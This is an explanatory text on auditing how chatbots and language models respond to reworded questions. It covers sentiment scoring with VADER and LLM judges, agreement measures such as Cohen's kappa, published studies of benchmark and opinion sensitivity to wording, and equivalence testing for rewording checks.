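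Some sentiment classifiers have only two labels, positive and negative. Griswold, Robbins and Pollard (2025), in *Stay Tuned*, found that the scores of one such model, SiEBERT, clustered around −1 and +1. A balanced answer still has to be labeled positive or negative, and a trivial change to it may flip the label. These classifiers can therefore exaggerate the changes between hedged answers.

A language model can read the whole answer and follow instructions about what to rate, but those instructions have to be specific. Burnham (2024), in *What is Sentiment Meant to Mean to Language Models?*, had three models label tweets for "sentiment", for positive or negative emotion, and for stance. When prompted only for "sentiment", the models mostly labelled emotion. A researcher who treated those labels as stances could expect at most about two-thirds of them to be correct.

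Griswold and colleagues compared all three approaches on tweets about Joe Biden and Donald Trump, using stance scores from two human coders as the standard. When asked for the stance on a named candidate, GPT-4o reached a correlation of 0.78 with the coders. SiEBERT's best correlation was 0.54, and VADER's worst was −0.10, no better than guessing, for the stance on Biden in tweets that mentioned both men. Asking the language models for sentiment instead of stance also worked relatively badly on tweets that mentioned both.

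Unlike a tweet, a long answer may support a ban in one paragraph and list objections in the next. The judge's instructions should specify which part counts, usually the final recommendation, and how to label conditional answers such as "yes, if the buses improve". If the only labels are "in favour", "against" and "neither", a judge may label that answer "in favour" one time and "neither" the next. A fourth label for conditional support avoids this problem. Rating some answers twice shows how much of an apparent change comes from the judge. When Griswold and colleagues repeated runs at temperature 0, some scores still changed, typically by up to 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1.

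### VADER in an audit of health advice

Scherr (2026), in *AI conversation audit*, used VADER on 1,320 simulated health conversations. Scherr, who works at the University of Augsburg, wrote a neutral question and a second version for each of 11 topics, such as diabetes and mental health. The second version added that the user had seen a social media influencer doing something related to the topic. Three OpenAI models answered each version 20 times through the API, all on 5 March 2026:

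11 topics × 2 versions × 3 models × 20 repeats = 1,320 answers.

Answers averaged 318 words and had a mean sentiment score of 0.68, but the models differed considerably. Each score in the table is derived from the overall average and the model's reported distance from it.

| Model | Average length in words | Average sentiment score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 227 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.2-chat | 305 | 0.70 |
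| GPT-5.2-thinking | 423 | 0.46 |

Scherr concludes that the most capable model was the coldest and GPT-4o the warmest, but the VADER scores are weak evidence of warmth. A longer answer about an illness can mention more symptoms and risks, and those words lower the score however kind the tone is. Within topics, longer answers did tend to score lower (correlation −0.24). Differences between topics accounted for 38% of the variance in sentiment, which also suggests that VADER was partly measuring the subject matter.

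The spread of the scores points to the problem with long texts. The standard deviation was 0.61, close to the maximum of 0.73 possible on a scale from −1 to +1 with an average of 0.68. Many answers must therefore have scored close to −1 or +1. Such scores reflect moderate changes in language poorly and make a change of sign look dramatic.

Mentioning an influencer lowered the average score by only about 0.04, which was not statistically significant. Scherr advises caution because the study had just a 40% chance (a power of 0.40) of detecting a medium-sized effect on sentiment. The power may be higher for this comparison because every topic appeared in both versions, so differences between topics largely cancel out. But the result compares averages, and individual answers could have changed a great deal without affecting it. Mentioning an influencer also adds information to the question, so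 this was not strictly a test of rewording.

### Four summaries of agreement

Once every answer has a score, an auditor needs to summarise how well the scores for the original and reworded questions agree. In this invented example, a chatbot answers six questions about city policy, each asked in two wordings.

| Proposal | Original | Reworded | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban cars from the centre | 0.6 | −0.4 | −1.0 |
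| Raise parking charges | −0.5 | 0.3 | +0.8 |
| Make buses free | 0.8 | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| Close roads outside schools | −0.3 | 0.2 | +0.5 |
| Build more cycle lanes | 0.7 | 0.8 | +0.1 |
| Lower the speed limit | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| **Average** | **0.3** | **0.3** | **0** |

The mean scores are equal, but half the answers changed sign, so the equal means are reassuring only if the audit reports just the mean.

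The correlation across questions is 0.19, so the original scores are poor predictors of the reworded ones. Correlation has the opposite weakness to the mean, because it misses a uniform shift. If every reworded answer scored 0.4 lower than the original, the correlation would be 1. A mixture of topics can also inflate it. In Scherr's data, topics accounted for 38% of the variance, so two answers chosen at random from the same topic would have an expected correlation of about 0.38, whatever the model or the version of the question.

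The mean absolute difference ignores the direction of each change, so increases and decreases don't cancel out. Here it is (1.0 + 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.3) / 6 = 0.47. This is usually the most informative of the four measures for individual questions, but it needs a noise baseline. An auditor who finds a difference of 0.47 between wordings and 0.45 between repeats of the same wording has found almost no wording effect.

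The share of flips is the easiest measure to explain to readers. For sentiment, it is the share of answers that change sign, which is 50% here, and it depends heavily on the cut-offs the auditor chooses. With the usual cut-offs, a move from 0.06 to −0.06 counts as a flip from positive to negative, but a fall from 0.9 to 0.1 does not count. The share of flips is a much better measure for stance, because stance categories mean something in themselves.

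### Cohen's kappa for stance labels

Cohen's kappa measures how much two sets of stance labels agree, correcting for matches expected by chance. It uses the same formula as Fleiss' kappa but calculates chance agreement from each set's totals separately.

Suppose an auditor labels the answers to 100 questions before and after rewording.

| | Reworded: in favour | Reworded: against | Reworded: neither | Total |
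|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: in favour | 34 | 2 | 4 | 40 |
| Original: against | 3 | 24 | 3 | 30 |
| Original: neither | 3 | 4 | 23 | 30 |
| Total | 40 | 30 | 30 | 100 |

The labels match on 34 + 24 + 23 = 81 questions. If the two sets had the same totals but no other connection, they would match on 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 34% of questions. Kappa is therefore

(0.81 − 0.34) / (1 − 0.34) = 0.71.

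Kappa counts all 19 changes equally, but only 5 are reversals between "in favour" and "against". The other 14 involve an answer with no position. Whether those matter as much as reversals depends on the audit, so it helps to publish the whole table.

Kappa can be low even when most labels match, if nearly all the answers fall in one class. Suppose the chatbot favours 95 of 100 proposals in each wording and opposes 5, but only one proposal is labelled "against" both times. Four answers change in each direction, so the labels match on 92 questions, more than in the first example. But chance agreement is now 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5%, and kappa is only (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.16.

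Both figures are correct. The chatbot's overall tendency to favour proposals is stable, but four of its five original objections disappeared under the new wording. Five cases are too few to measure well how unstable its objections are. If three of the five had remained, with the same totals, kappa would have been 0.58. If all 100 answers were "in favour" in both wordings, chance agreement would be 100% and kappa would be undefined (0 divided by 0). An auditor in this position should report the raw counts and, if the rare stance matters, add questions likely to produce it.

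### Reading meaning and sentiment together

Two answers can agree or disagree in meaning and, separately, in sentiment, which gives four combinations. Suppose the original reply about the city centre is "Yes, ban cars. Cleaner air would make the centre a pleasure to visit." The judgements of meaning in the table come from a method that can detect a reversal.

| Meaning | Sentiment | Reworded question's reply | What changed |
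|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | Agrees | "Yes. Without cars, the air would be cleaner and visiting would be a pleasure." | Only the words |
| Agrees | Disagrees | "Yes, ban cars. The filthy air makes the centre miserable to visit." | The same advice and reason, in grim language |
| Disagrees | Agrees | "No, keep cars. Easy access makes the centre a pleasure to visit." | The advice reversed, in equally cheerful language |
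| Disagrees | Disagrees | "No. A ban would be a disaster for struggling shops." | Both the advice and the language |

The second combination matters in an audit of how a chatbot treats distressed users, for example, but hardly at all in one that counts recommendations. The third is the most dangerous for auditors who rely on software, because if they checked only cosine similarity and sentiment, they would probably miss a reversed recommendation. The two replies share a topic and several words, so their cosine similarity would probably be high, and their sentiment is almost the same.

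An auditor who also labels stance can still miss serious changes. If two answers differ only in whether they give the voter registration deadline as 6 May or 16 May, their sentiment scores are identical, because VADER's word list assigns no value to dates. Neither answer takes a stance, so the stance labels also match, and one extra digit barely affects the embedding of a long text.

A missing warning is almost as hard to detect. Suppose an answer about a medicine has a VADER sum of 8, including −2 from a sentence about a dangerous interaction with alcohol. If the reworded question produces the same answer without that sentence, a reader could end up in hospital, but the compound score only rises from 0.90 to 0.93. The advice to take the medicine and most of the text are the same, so the answers agree by all of these measures.

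To catch such changes, an auditor can list the facts and warnings a good answer to each question must contain, then check both answers against the list. The list should be written before the auditor sees any answers. This takes more work than running a similarity score because someone who knows the subject has to write the list. The auditor can save effort by writing lists only for questions where a wrong detail or an omission could do harm.

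## What rewording does to test scores and stated opinions

Studies of rewording have reached seemingly incompatible conclusions. Some found that a small change in wording was enough to reorder a ranking of models, while others found that models answered much the same regardless of wording. Most of this research uses benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with an answer key, because a program can score them automatically. Fewer studies cover opinion questions, which have no answer key.

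### Early results from reworded instructions

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) ran a large early study, *State of What Art?*, with 20 models, 39 tasks and about 6.5 million answers. They reworded the instruction that introduces the test questions and left the questions unchanged. For most tasks, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the new instructions, usually more than 200 per task, and annotators removed the 10–16% that were faulty. The models then answered 100 questions with each instruction.

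The models' rankings often changed with the instruction. On ten simple language tasks, such as finding a rhyming word, agreement between the rankings was only 0.27 to 0.54, where 1 means the models' order is the same under every instruction and 0 means the orders have nothing in common. On 15 harder tasks, agreement was 0.63 to 0.87. In a task about words that sound alike, GPT-3.5 Turbo was the best of four OpenAI models under one instruction and the worst under another.

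Some of this disagreement may come from the study's design. With 100 questions, a score of 50% has a standard error of 5 points, so closely matched models can swap ranks by chance. On 29 of the 39 tasks, the scoring program accepted only an exact match with the expected answer, so a correct answer in an unexpected form counted as wrong. The models are also several generations old.

### New questions with the same answer options

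In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o mini to write five rewordings of each of almost 53,000 questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks. The benchmarks cover school science, common sense, reading comprehension and general knowledge. The researchers kept the four answer options and their order the same, then tested 34 models, the newest from late 2024.

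The rankings barely changed. Lunardi and colleagues compared them using Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau was above 0.9 on all six benchmarks, so fewer than 5% of pairs switched order. But the models' average accuracy ranged from 24% to 87%, and with such a wide spread even large changes in score would leave most pairs in the same order.

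Most models scored lower on the reworded questions. On MMLU, the test of general knowledge, 28 models did worse, 5 did about the same and 1 did better. The researchers drew 1,000 random mixtures of wordings and classed a model as doing worse if its original score was above the middle half of the results. On a benchmark with thousands of questions, a model's scores on such mixtures differ very little, so a small loss is enough to class it as doing worse, and the counts give little indication of how large the losses were.

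Individual answers changed more often. When a model answered all six wordings of a question, it gave at least two different answers to 15–30% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. That average includes six of the 34 models that had almost the same scores as one another on every benchmark (22% on one, 25% on the next, and so on), as they would if they always picked the same option number. A model that did this would be perfectly consistent, but its answers would be useless. More consistent models tended to be less accurate among those with up to 15 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), but more accurate among larger models, where the correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.79.

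Lunardi and colleagues did not have people check the reworded questions. They point out that the models averaged 54% on both the first and the fifth version of each question. This shows that neither version was systematically harder, but both could contain faulty questions that lower the score.

They also suggest that models had memorised some of the original questions during training, since these benchmarks have been on the web for years. A model that recognised the old wording could lose that advantage when the question was reworded. The evidence is weak, because it comes from comparing six benchmarks by age and the trend was not statistically significant. If the explanation is right, the loss would not carry over to an audit with newly written questions, which no model has seen in any wording.

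### Synonyms, sentence structure and technical terms

A rewording can replace words, rearrange the sentence or do both. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) tested the two kinds of change separately on 23 models, including the 2025 models GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS-120b (an open model). They used Llama 3.3 70B to rewrite the questions, either by substituting synonyms or by changing the grammar, for example from active to passive voice.

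| Benchmark | Average loss with synonyms | Average loss with new sentence structure | Kendall's tau, synonyms | Kendall's tau, sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (15,858 multiple-choice questions) | 7.7 points | 1.6 points | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| SQuAD (1,000 questions about a passage) | 3.4 points | 2.7 points | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| AMEGA (135 open medical questions, scored out of 50) | 1.25 points | 0.54 points | 0.89 | 0.87 |

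Kostić and colleagues conclude that models rely more on familiar words than on an understanding of grammar. But their example from MMLU suggests another reason for the large loss. The correct answer to the original question, about Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others, is "Hierarchy of needs". The synonym version changed this to "Ladder of necessities" and changed another option, "Expectancy-value", to "Anticipation-benefit". These are names of theories, and a psychology student might also hesitate over the new ones. The rewriting model was told to preserve technical terms but evidently did not always do so.

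This would also explain why larger models lost more on MMLU. A model that doesn't know the term "hierarchy of needs" does no worse when rewording removes it. Llama 3.2 1B, which scored 25.7% on the original questions, lost 0.9 points, while GPT-OSS-120b, which scored 86.1%, lost 9.7. On the other two benchmarks, larger models tended to lose less than smaller ones.

The figure for sentence structure is probably a better guide to the effect of careful rewording. On MMLU it was 1.8 points for GPT-5 mini and 2.1 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

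With 23 models there are 253 pairs, so a tau of 0.98 means that about 3 pairs changed order, and a tau of 0.87 means that about 16 did. Kostić and colleagues describe rankings as fragile on complex tasks, but the number of close scores may matter as much as complexity. On AMEGA, 15 of the 23 models scored between 34 and 40 out of 50, so a change of one point could move a model past several others. On MMLU, scores ranged from 13% to 86%.

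### Typing errors, padding and paraphrase

The October 2026 revision of *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reports that changes that preserve a question's meaning lowered average performance by up to about 21% and altered the ranking of models in 63% of cases. The tests cover eight benchmarks and eight main models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

Only some of the changes were rewordings. The others were typing errors, missing or extra spaces, irrelevant characters around the prompt, and added text such as an emotional appeal. The 21% comes from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. Its accuracy on six multiple-choice benchmarks fell from 43.5% to 21.9% when the researchers put five quotation marks at each end of the text.

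GPT-4o reworded the questions by replacing words, changing the sentence structure or paraphrasing freely. Annotators rated about 98% of its paraphrases 4 or 5 out of 5. The table shows how many percentage points rewording changed accuracy on the six benchmarks, with no worked examples in the prompt.

| Model | Original accuracy | New words | New sentence structure | Free paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
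| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | −0.1 | −0.4 | +0.1 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0% | −4.8 | −5.7 | −4.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5% | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5% | −0.2 | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.7% | −0.6 | −1.2 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | −0.8 | −0.9 | −0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7% | +1.9 | +2.4 | +2.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | +2.7 | +1.8 | +3.2 |

Rewording the questions lowered scores only slightly, or raised them, for seven of the eight models. Romanou and colleagues suggest that a language model's paraphrase may be easier to answer than the original because it standardises the language. If so, rewordings by real users could affect scores more.

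Kostić and colleagues also tested Llama 3.3 70B, which lost 9.3 points on MMLU when synonyms replaced the original words. Here it lost an average of 0.8 points across six benchmarks, including MMLU, when the words were changed. The sets of benchmarks differ, but a gap this large suggests that how the synonyms were chosen mattered more than the model's sensitivity to wording.

GPT-5 is the exception, and its result is hard to explain. It also lost 3.7 points when the only change was extra spaces around punctuation, while the other models lost at most 1.1. Something other than the new wording may therefore have lowered most of GPT-5's scores. Its 95% confidence interval for the largest loss from paraphrasing runs from 0.7 to 12.4 points, so the loss varied greatly between benchmarks. The researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning to reduce computing costs, whereas many users will have it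 reason for longer.

Romanou and colleagues attribute up to half of the variance in a model's right and wrong answers to changes in the prompt. They ran each version of a question only once, without a noise baseline, so they describe this share as an upper limit.

The 63% figure for rankings covers every type of change and counts any swap among six open models. For the three kinds of rewording, the average rank correlation with the original order was 0.84 to 0.89 without worked examples and 0.92 to 0.93 with them. Among six models, swapping one pair of neighbours gives a correlation of 0.94, and swapping two separate pairs gives 0.89.

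### The argument that rigid scoring is to blame

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from the way researchers score answers. Their argument has five steps:

1. Developers train chat models on instructions in many different phrasings. It would be surprising if a new phrasing made such a model fail.
2. Many studies that reported such failures scored answers mechanically. Their programs either looked for a fixed pattern in the text or compared the probabilities that the model gave to the answer options.
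3. A new prompt can change the form of an answer without changing its content. The model may write "fifty years" instead of "50 years".
4. Mechanical scoring gives such an answer little or no credit, and the number of answers affected depends on the prompt.
5. If this is the main cause, most of the sensitivity should disappear when the scorer compares meanings.

They tested the last step, scoring, by comparing two methods across seven models, six benchmarks and 12 prompt templates. In one method, an LLM judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, compared each written answer with the correct one. The other method was mechanical and used probabilities instead of written answers on the multiple-choice benchmarks, so the two methods could not always score the same answers.

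On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of the open model Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates under mechanical scoring. The standard deviation was 28 points under mechanical scoring and 0.5 points under the judge. The table gives the average rank correlation between the model rankings from different templates. Its last column comes from a separate check, in which people marked one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates.

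| Benchmark | Ranking agreement, mechanical scoring | Ranking agreement, LLM judge | Questions marked the same under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA (school science) | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
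| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | No mechanical scorer | 0.81 | 88% |

The result for MATH also supports the argument. The benchmark's mechanical scorer can detect when two differently written formulas are equal, and it produced rankings as stable as the judge's.

Human markers agreed closely with the judge, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.92 across all six benchmarks, although it was only 0.67 on NarrativeQA. This agreement makes it unlikely that the scores were stable because the judge was lenient and accepted nearly every answer.

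Hua and colleagues take the last column as further evidence that models are robust, because the markers' verdicts were identical under all 12 templates for 73% of the questions overall. But it also means that on 27% of the questions the model was right under some templates and wrong under others, even though the scoring was sound. On MATH, the average and the ranking were steady while about a third of the questions changed between right and wrong. (The MATH templates also varied the worked examples in the prompt, which may have added to the changes.)

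The templates changed the instructions and the answer-option labels but not the question itself. The experiment is therefore a strong reply to studies of reworded instructions, including the one by Mizrahi and colleagues, but it gives much less information about what happens when an auditor rewords the question.

### Whether the 2026 results answer the argument

Kostić and colleagues found that models scored lower on reworded MMLU questions, and rigid scoring cannot easily explain the drop. They used the same prompt format for the original and reworded questions, so a strict scorer should have penalised both versions about equally. Scores also fell on AMEGA, even though a language model graded those answers against medical guidelines.

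The SQuAD results fit the argument better. Replacing words with synonyms lowered the share of answers that exactly matched the key by an average of 4.2 points across the 23 models. Scores for similarity in meaning, which give partial credit for a paraphrase, fell by an average of 1.8 points. Part of that difference may reflect the scale, since similarity scores started higher and had less room to vary.

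*Brittlebench* contains even clearer signs of formatting failures. Its scoring program counted only a letter inside a special answer tag. When the prompt contained worked examples and quotation marks around the text, Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.7%, although random guessing would give 20–25%. A model that had only become worse at the questions would not fall that far below chance, so many of its answers were probably missing the tag.

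The 2026 studies are therefore consistent with most of the argument. The largest drops in *Brittlebench* come from formatting, and rewording had little effect on most models' average scores. The argument does not explain the changes in individual answers, which Hua and colleagues' human markers also observed.

### The wording of answer options

Probability scoring depends on how the benchmark's author worded the answer options. A program calculates the probability the model assigns to each option's text as a continuation of the question, and counts the most probable option as the model's answer, without having the model write anything. A model that can answer the question correctly may still give a higher probability to a wrong option in more familiar words.

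In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) trained two small English models on the same facts in different words. The first was trained on the original documents, and the second on versions that a language model had translated into Spanish and back. Under standard scoring, the first model still scored 2.3 points higher on school science questions and 4.4 points higher on a test of completing everyday stories.

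The proposed remedy, ParaEval, adds up to five paraphrases of every option, right or wrong, and scores the option by its most probable wording. This reduced the gap on the science questions to 0.1 points and put the second model ahead by 1.3 points on the story test. If the gap had come from facts that back-translation removed from the second model's training data, new wordings of the options would not have closed it.

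When the researchers replaced only the correct answer option with its most probable paraphrase, accuracy on science questions rose by 8 to 14 points, depending on the size of the model. It fell by 12 or 13 points when they reworded only the wrong options in the same way. The direction was inevitable, because choosing the most probable wording can only help an option, but the size of the changes shows how much a score can depend on phrasing. Janeiro and colleagues found the same pattern in open models with 70 and 120 billion parameters.

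The models tended to assign higher probabilities to short, standard terms. For example, they gave "Streak test" a higher probability than a description of dragging a mineral across a tile. A similar tendency may have contributed to the losses with "Ladder of necessities", although Kostić and colleagues had their models choose an option and did not compare probabilities.

This problem affects published benchmark scores that an auditor may want to cite, especially comparisons between models with different training data. It does not directly affect an audit in which someone reads a chatbot's written replies, because that kind of audit does not use probability scoring.

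### Opinions under forced and free answers

Researchers studying opinions must also decide whether to make the model choose an option. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) examined this in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* using the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 statements that places people on an economic and a social axis. Most earlier studies that used the test had forced models to choose one of its options.

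Röttger and colleagues found that models gave substantively different answers when they were not forced to choose. The answers also changed with how the prompt forced the choice, how it was paraphrased, and whether models could reply at length, as they would to a real user. An auditor who rewords a forced-choice question ten times may therefore get the same answer each time and still not know what the chatbot tells people who ask about the subject in their own way.

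Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* Their 8,000 questions, counting every rewording and translation, covered more than 300 topics. Large models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, were reasonably consistent across rewordings, across related questions on a topic, between multiple-choice and open answers, and between languages. They were at least as consistent as the study's 165 human participants. Models were less consistent on controversial topics, such as euthanasia, than on uncontroversial ones.

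Part of the disagreement comes from how Moore and colleagues measured consistency. For multiple-choice questions, they compared the probabilities of the options, not just the model's most likely answer. If rewording lowers the probability of "yes" from 51% to 49%, the most likely answer changes, but this measure shows almost perfect consistency because the probabilities barely moved. If the probability of "yes" falls from 99% to 55%, the most likely answer stays the same, but the measure shows a substantial change.

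The rewordings were also mild. One pair was "Do you think that euthanasia is morally acceptable?" and "In your view, is euthanasia morally acceptable?" The researchers read all the English rewordings and removed three of the 657 on controversial topics because the meaning had changed.

### Two hundred opinion questions

In *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt*, Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026) asked five models, at temperature 0, 200 opinion questions about technology, public policy, work and education, with five rewordings of each. They required the models to answer "Yes", "No" or "Neither" and counted the answers.

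The share of answers to a question that matched the most common one averaged about 90–91% across questions for DeepSeek Reasoner, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It was lower for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B.

Even the steadiest models, with a rate of 91%, changed their answer at least once on somewhere between 15% and 45% of the questions. With five rewordings, a 91% rate means that an average of 0.45 answers per question differed from the most common one. If every affected question had just one differing answer, 45% of the questions were affected. At the other extreme, the answers to each affected question split two, two and one, so three differed from the most common answer and 15% of the questions were affected.

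Cohen's kappa was 0.64 to 0.67 for the three steadier models and 0.31 for the other two, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. The low values are probably due to these two models strongly favoring one answer, which can make kappa low even when most answers match. The two models also agreed with each other on 92.9% of the prompts, as would be expected if both nearly always chose the same option.

Some of the rewordings changed the meaning of the question. One original asks whether higher education should be provided "at no cost to students". A rewording asks whether it would be fair to make university "accessible without financial burden", which grants or cheap loans might achieve without abolishing fees. Another asks about governments eliminating tuition fees, which would still leave students with living costs. One author checked the rewordings and adjusted about 7% of them, but some of the rest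 are still debatable, and a model could reasonably answer them differently. Each wording also received only one answer, so there is no measure of how much answers vary when the wording stays the same, although temperature 0 should have kept that variation low.

The choice of model affected the answers much more than the wording did. Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed with each of the other models on only 33–48% of the prompts, but it gave its most common answer about 90% of the time across rewordings. A finding that Claude answered differently from the other models would easily have held under rewording, though a quoted answer to one particular question might not have.

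### Four kinds of stability

These findings conflict much less when we account for what each study counted as stable. An audit may report a single answer, an average over many questions, a ranking of models or the direction of a difference. The table shows the evidence for each.

| What the audit reports | What happened after rewording |
|---|---|
| A single answer | Models gave two or more answers to 15–30% of benchmark questions across six wordings (Lunardi and colleagues) and to roughly 15–45% of opinion questions across five (steadiest models, Alhetelah and Ahmad) |
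| An average | Accuracy changed by about 0–3 points for seven of eight models (Romanou and colleagues), and fell by 7.7 points on MMLU when synonyms also replaced technical terms (Kostić and colleagues) |
| A ranking of models | Fewer than 5% of pairs changed order among 34 models of very different ability (Lunardi and colleagues), while close competitors swapped places more often (Kostić and colleagues) |
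| A direction | Large differences between models' opinions were much bigger than the changes due to rewording (Alhetelah and Ahmad) |

Average accuracy can stay steady even when many answers change, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. If rewording turns 8% of answers from wrong to right and 9% from right to wrong, 17% of answers change but accuracy falls by only one point. Rankings can be even steadier, because models stay in the same order if their scores all fall by about the same amount. This happened on MMLU, where substituting synonyms lowered the 23 models' scores by an average of 7.7 points but hardly affected their ranking.

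The direction of a finding can stay the same even when all three of the others change. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites 2024 work by David Rozado, which found that models' political leanings pointed the same way on different questionnaires. This is compatible with the instability that Röttger and colleagues observed, because a model can change its answers to several of the 62 statements and still end up on the same side of the compass. However, the questionnaires may agree partly because they share a format, since a model may lean differently when it can answer freely.

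The evidence on current models is strongest for averages. The score of Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, changed by at most 0.4 points in *Brittlebench*. In the rewording check on ProtectionBench, which included models from 2026, the share of answers that put the person or animal first moved by 1 to 6 points. GPT-5 lost about 5 points, so an auditor cannot assume that the change will be small for every model. Rankings of current models are probably reliable only where the gaps between models are clearly larger than these changes.

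None of these studies supports treating a single answer as stable. Larger and more accurate models were more consistent in the study by Lunardi and colleagues, so current models may well change their answers less often on factual questions. There is less reason to expect this for opinions, because greater knowledge does not settle a disputed question. The opinion studies here mostly tested models from early 2025 or before, so there is little data on how often current chatbots change their stated opinions after a careful rewording.

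## What a passed rewording check does and does not establish

Suppose an auditor finds that a health chatbot advises people to see a doctor in 60% of its answers. The auditor rewords the questions, asks them again, gets 61%, and writes that the finding does not depend on wording. That conclusion rests on four premises:

1. The rewordings kept the meaning of the questions.
2. The measure would have registered a change that matters.
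3. The auditor compared enough answers.
4. The rewordings represent the wordings that matter.

Careful work and enough data can support the first three claims. The last is much harder to defend, because all the rewordings of a test question have a lot in common.

### Changed meanings and near-copies

Checks on meaning let some bad rewordings through. *SPARTA* (2025), a study of paraphrases designed to make models fail, reports that language models often accept paraphrases that are too long or read like riddles. The study therefore accepted only paraphrases with the top score and discarded any that were too far from the original.

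Rewordings that change a question's meaning are mainly a problem for interpreting a failed check. They usually make the check harder to pass, so a finding that holds up under a few of them is probably robust to good rewordings too. A passed check would mislead only if the changes in meaning happened to cancel out a wording effect, which is unlikely across many questions.

Near-copies weaken a passed rewording check more than changes in meaning do, because they barely test the wording. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) discarded rewordings that shared 80% or more of their words with the original, then used an LLM judge and a two-way entailment test to check the meaning. Human annotators judged that 92–98% of about 1,250 resulting pairs asked exactly the same thing, depending on the benchmark.

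### Could the measure have registered a change?

A trial that finds two drugs equally effective proves little if it could not have told a good drug from a useless one. Drug regulators use the term "assay sensitivity" for a trial's ability to detect a difference between treatments when there is one (notice on GovInfo, the US government's publications site).

An auditor can demonstrate the same ability by including questions with deliberately changed meanings. ProtectionBench, the test of whether models put a safe person or animal ahead of an object at risk, has two such controls of ten questions each. In one original question, a cat jumps down towards a carpet as a porcelain cup falls towards a tiled floor. The "neutral" control replaces the cat with a rubber ball. In the "reverse" control, the cat falls from a high balcony and the cup falls towards a padded box.

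Li and colleagues found that GLM 5.3 Flash put the person or animal first in 17.5% of its answers to the original questions and 95% of its answers to the reverse control. In the neutral control, it always dealt with the fragile object first. The labels could change, so their stability under rewording was informative. But a jump from 17.5% to 95% shows only that the measure detects very large changes. An auditor worried about a shift of 5 points needs a finer control, such as reversing 5 of every 100 answers by hand.

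Even with a sound measure, an auditor who looks only at the average can miss changes in individual results. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, Faghih and colleagues compared each model's result on the original question with its most common result across all the wordings. The small model Qwen3 1.7B was 16.9% accurate both ways, but its result differed on 23% of the questions. Some of these changes were presumably between a wrong answer and no answer, which does not affect accuracy.

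The auditor may fairly reply that a report needs only stable averages if it quotes no individual answers.

### Why "no significant difference" is not sameness

Auditors often support a claim of robustness by reporting no significant difference between answers to the original and reworded questions. This result, a high p-value, means that the data would be unsurprising if rewording had no effect. The same data may be equally unsurprising if rewording has a considerable effect, especially in a small sample.

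Researchers outside AI also often mistake a non-significant result for evidence of no effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, searched a psychology journal for the words "no effect" and found them in 108 articles. In almost all of them, the claim was based only on a non-significant result.

The table shows two invented versions of the health audit. Each question gets one answer in its original wording and one in a new wording. In both versions, 15% of the answers change.

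| | 600 questions | 60 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that changed to "see a doctor" | 48 | 5 |
| Answers that changed from "see a doctor" | 42 | 4 |
| Change in the share advising a doctor | +1.0 points | +1.7 points |
| p-value | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| 90% confidence interval for the change | −1.6 to +3.6 points | −6.6 to +9.9 points |

Neither change is significant. The smaller check has the higher p-value, but it provides weaker evidence that the share stayed the same because its interval is more than three times as wide. If rewording raised the share by 5 points, a check of the smaller size would still find no significant difference about five times out of six. An auditor who counted that result as a pass could therefore make passing more likely by asking fewer questions.

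Very large samples create the opposite problem. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) points out that in its sample of more than 11,000 paired trials, even an effect far too small to matter will be statistically significant.

### Equivalence testing

No study can show that a difference is exactly zero. It can show that any difference is too small to matter, which is the purpose of equivalence testing. For a rewording check, the procedure is:

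1. Before collecting the answers, fix a margin, which is the smallest change in the finding that would matter.
2. Calculate the change and its 90% confidence interval.
3. Conclude that the two sets of answers are equivalent only if the whole interval lies inside the margin.

With yes/no labels and one answer per wording, suppose that b answers out of n change in one direction and c in the other. Then

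change = (b − c) / n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

90% interval = change ± 1.645 × standard error.

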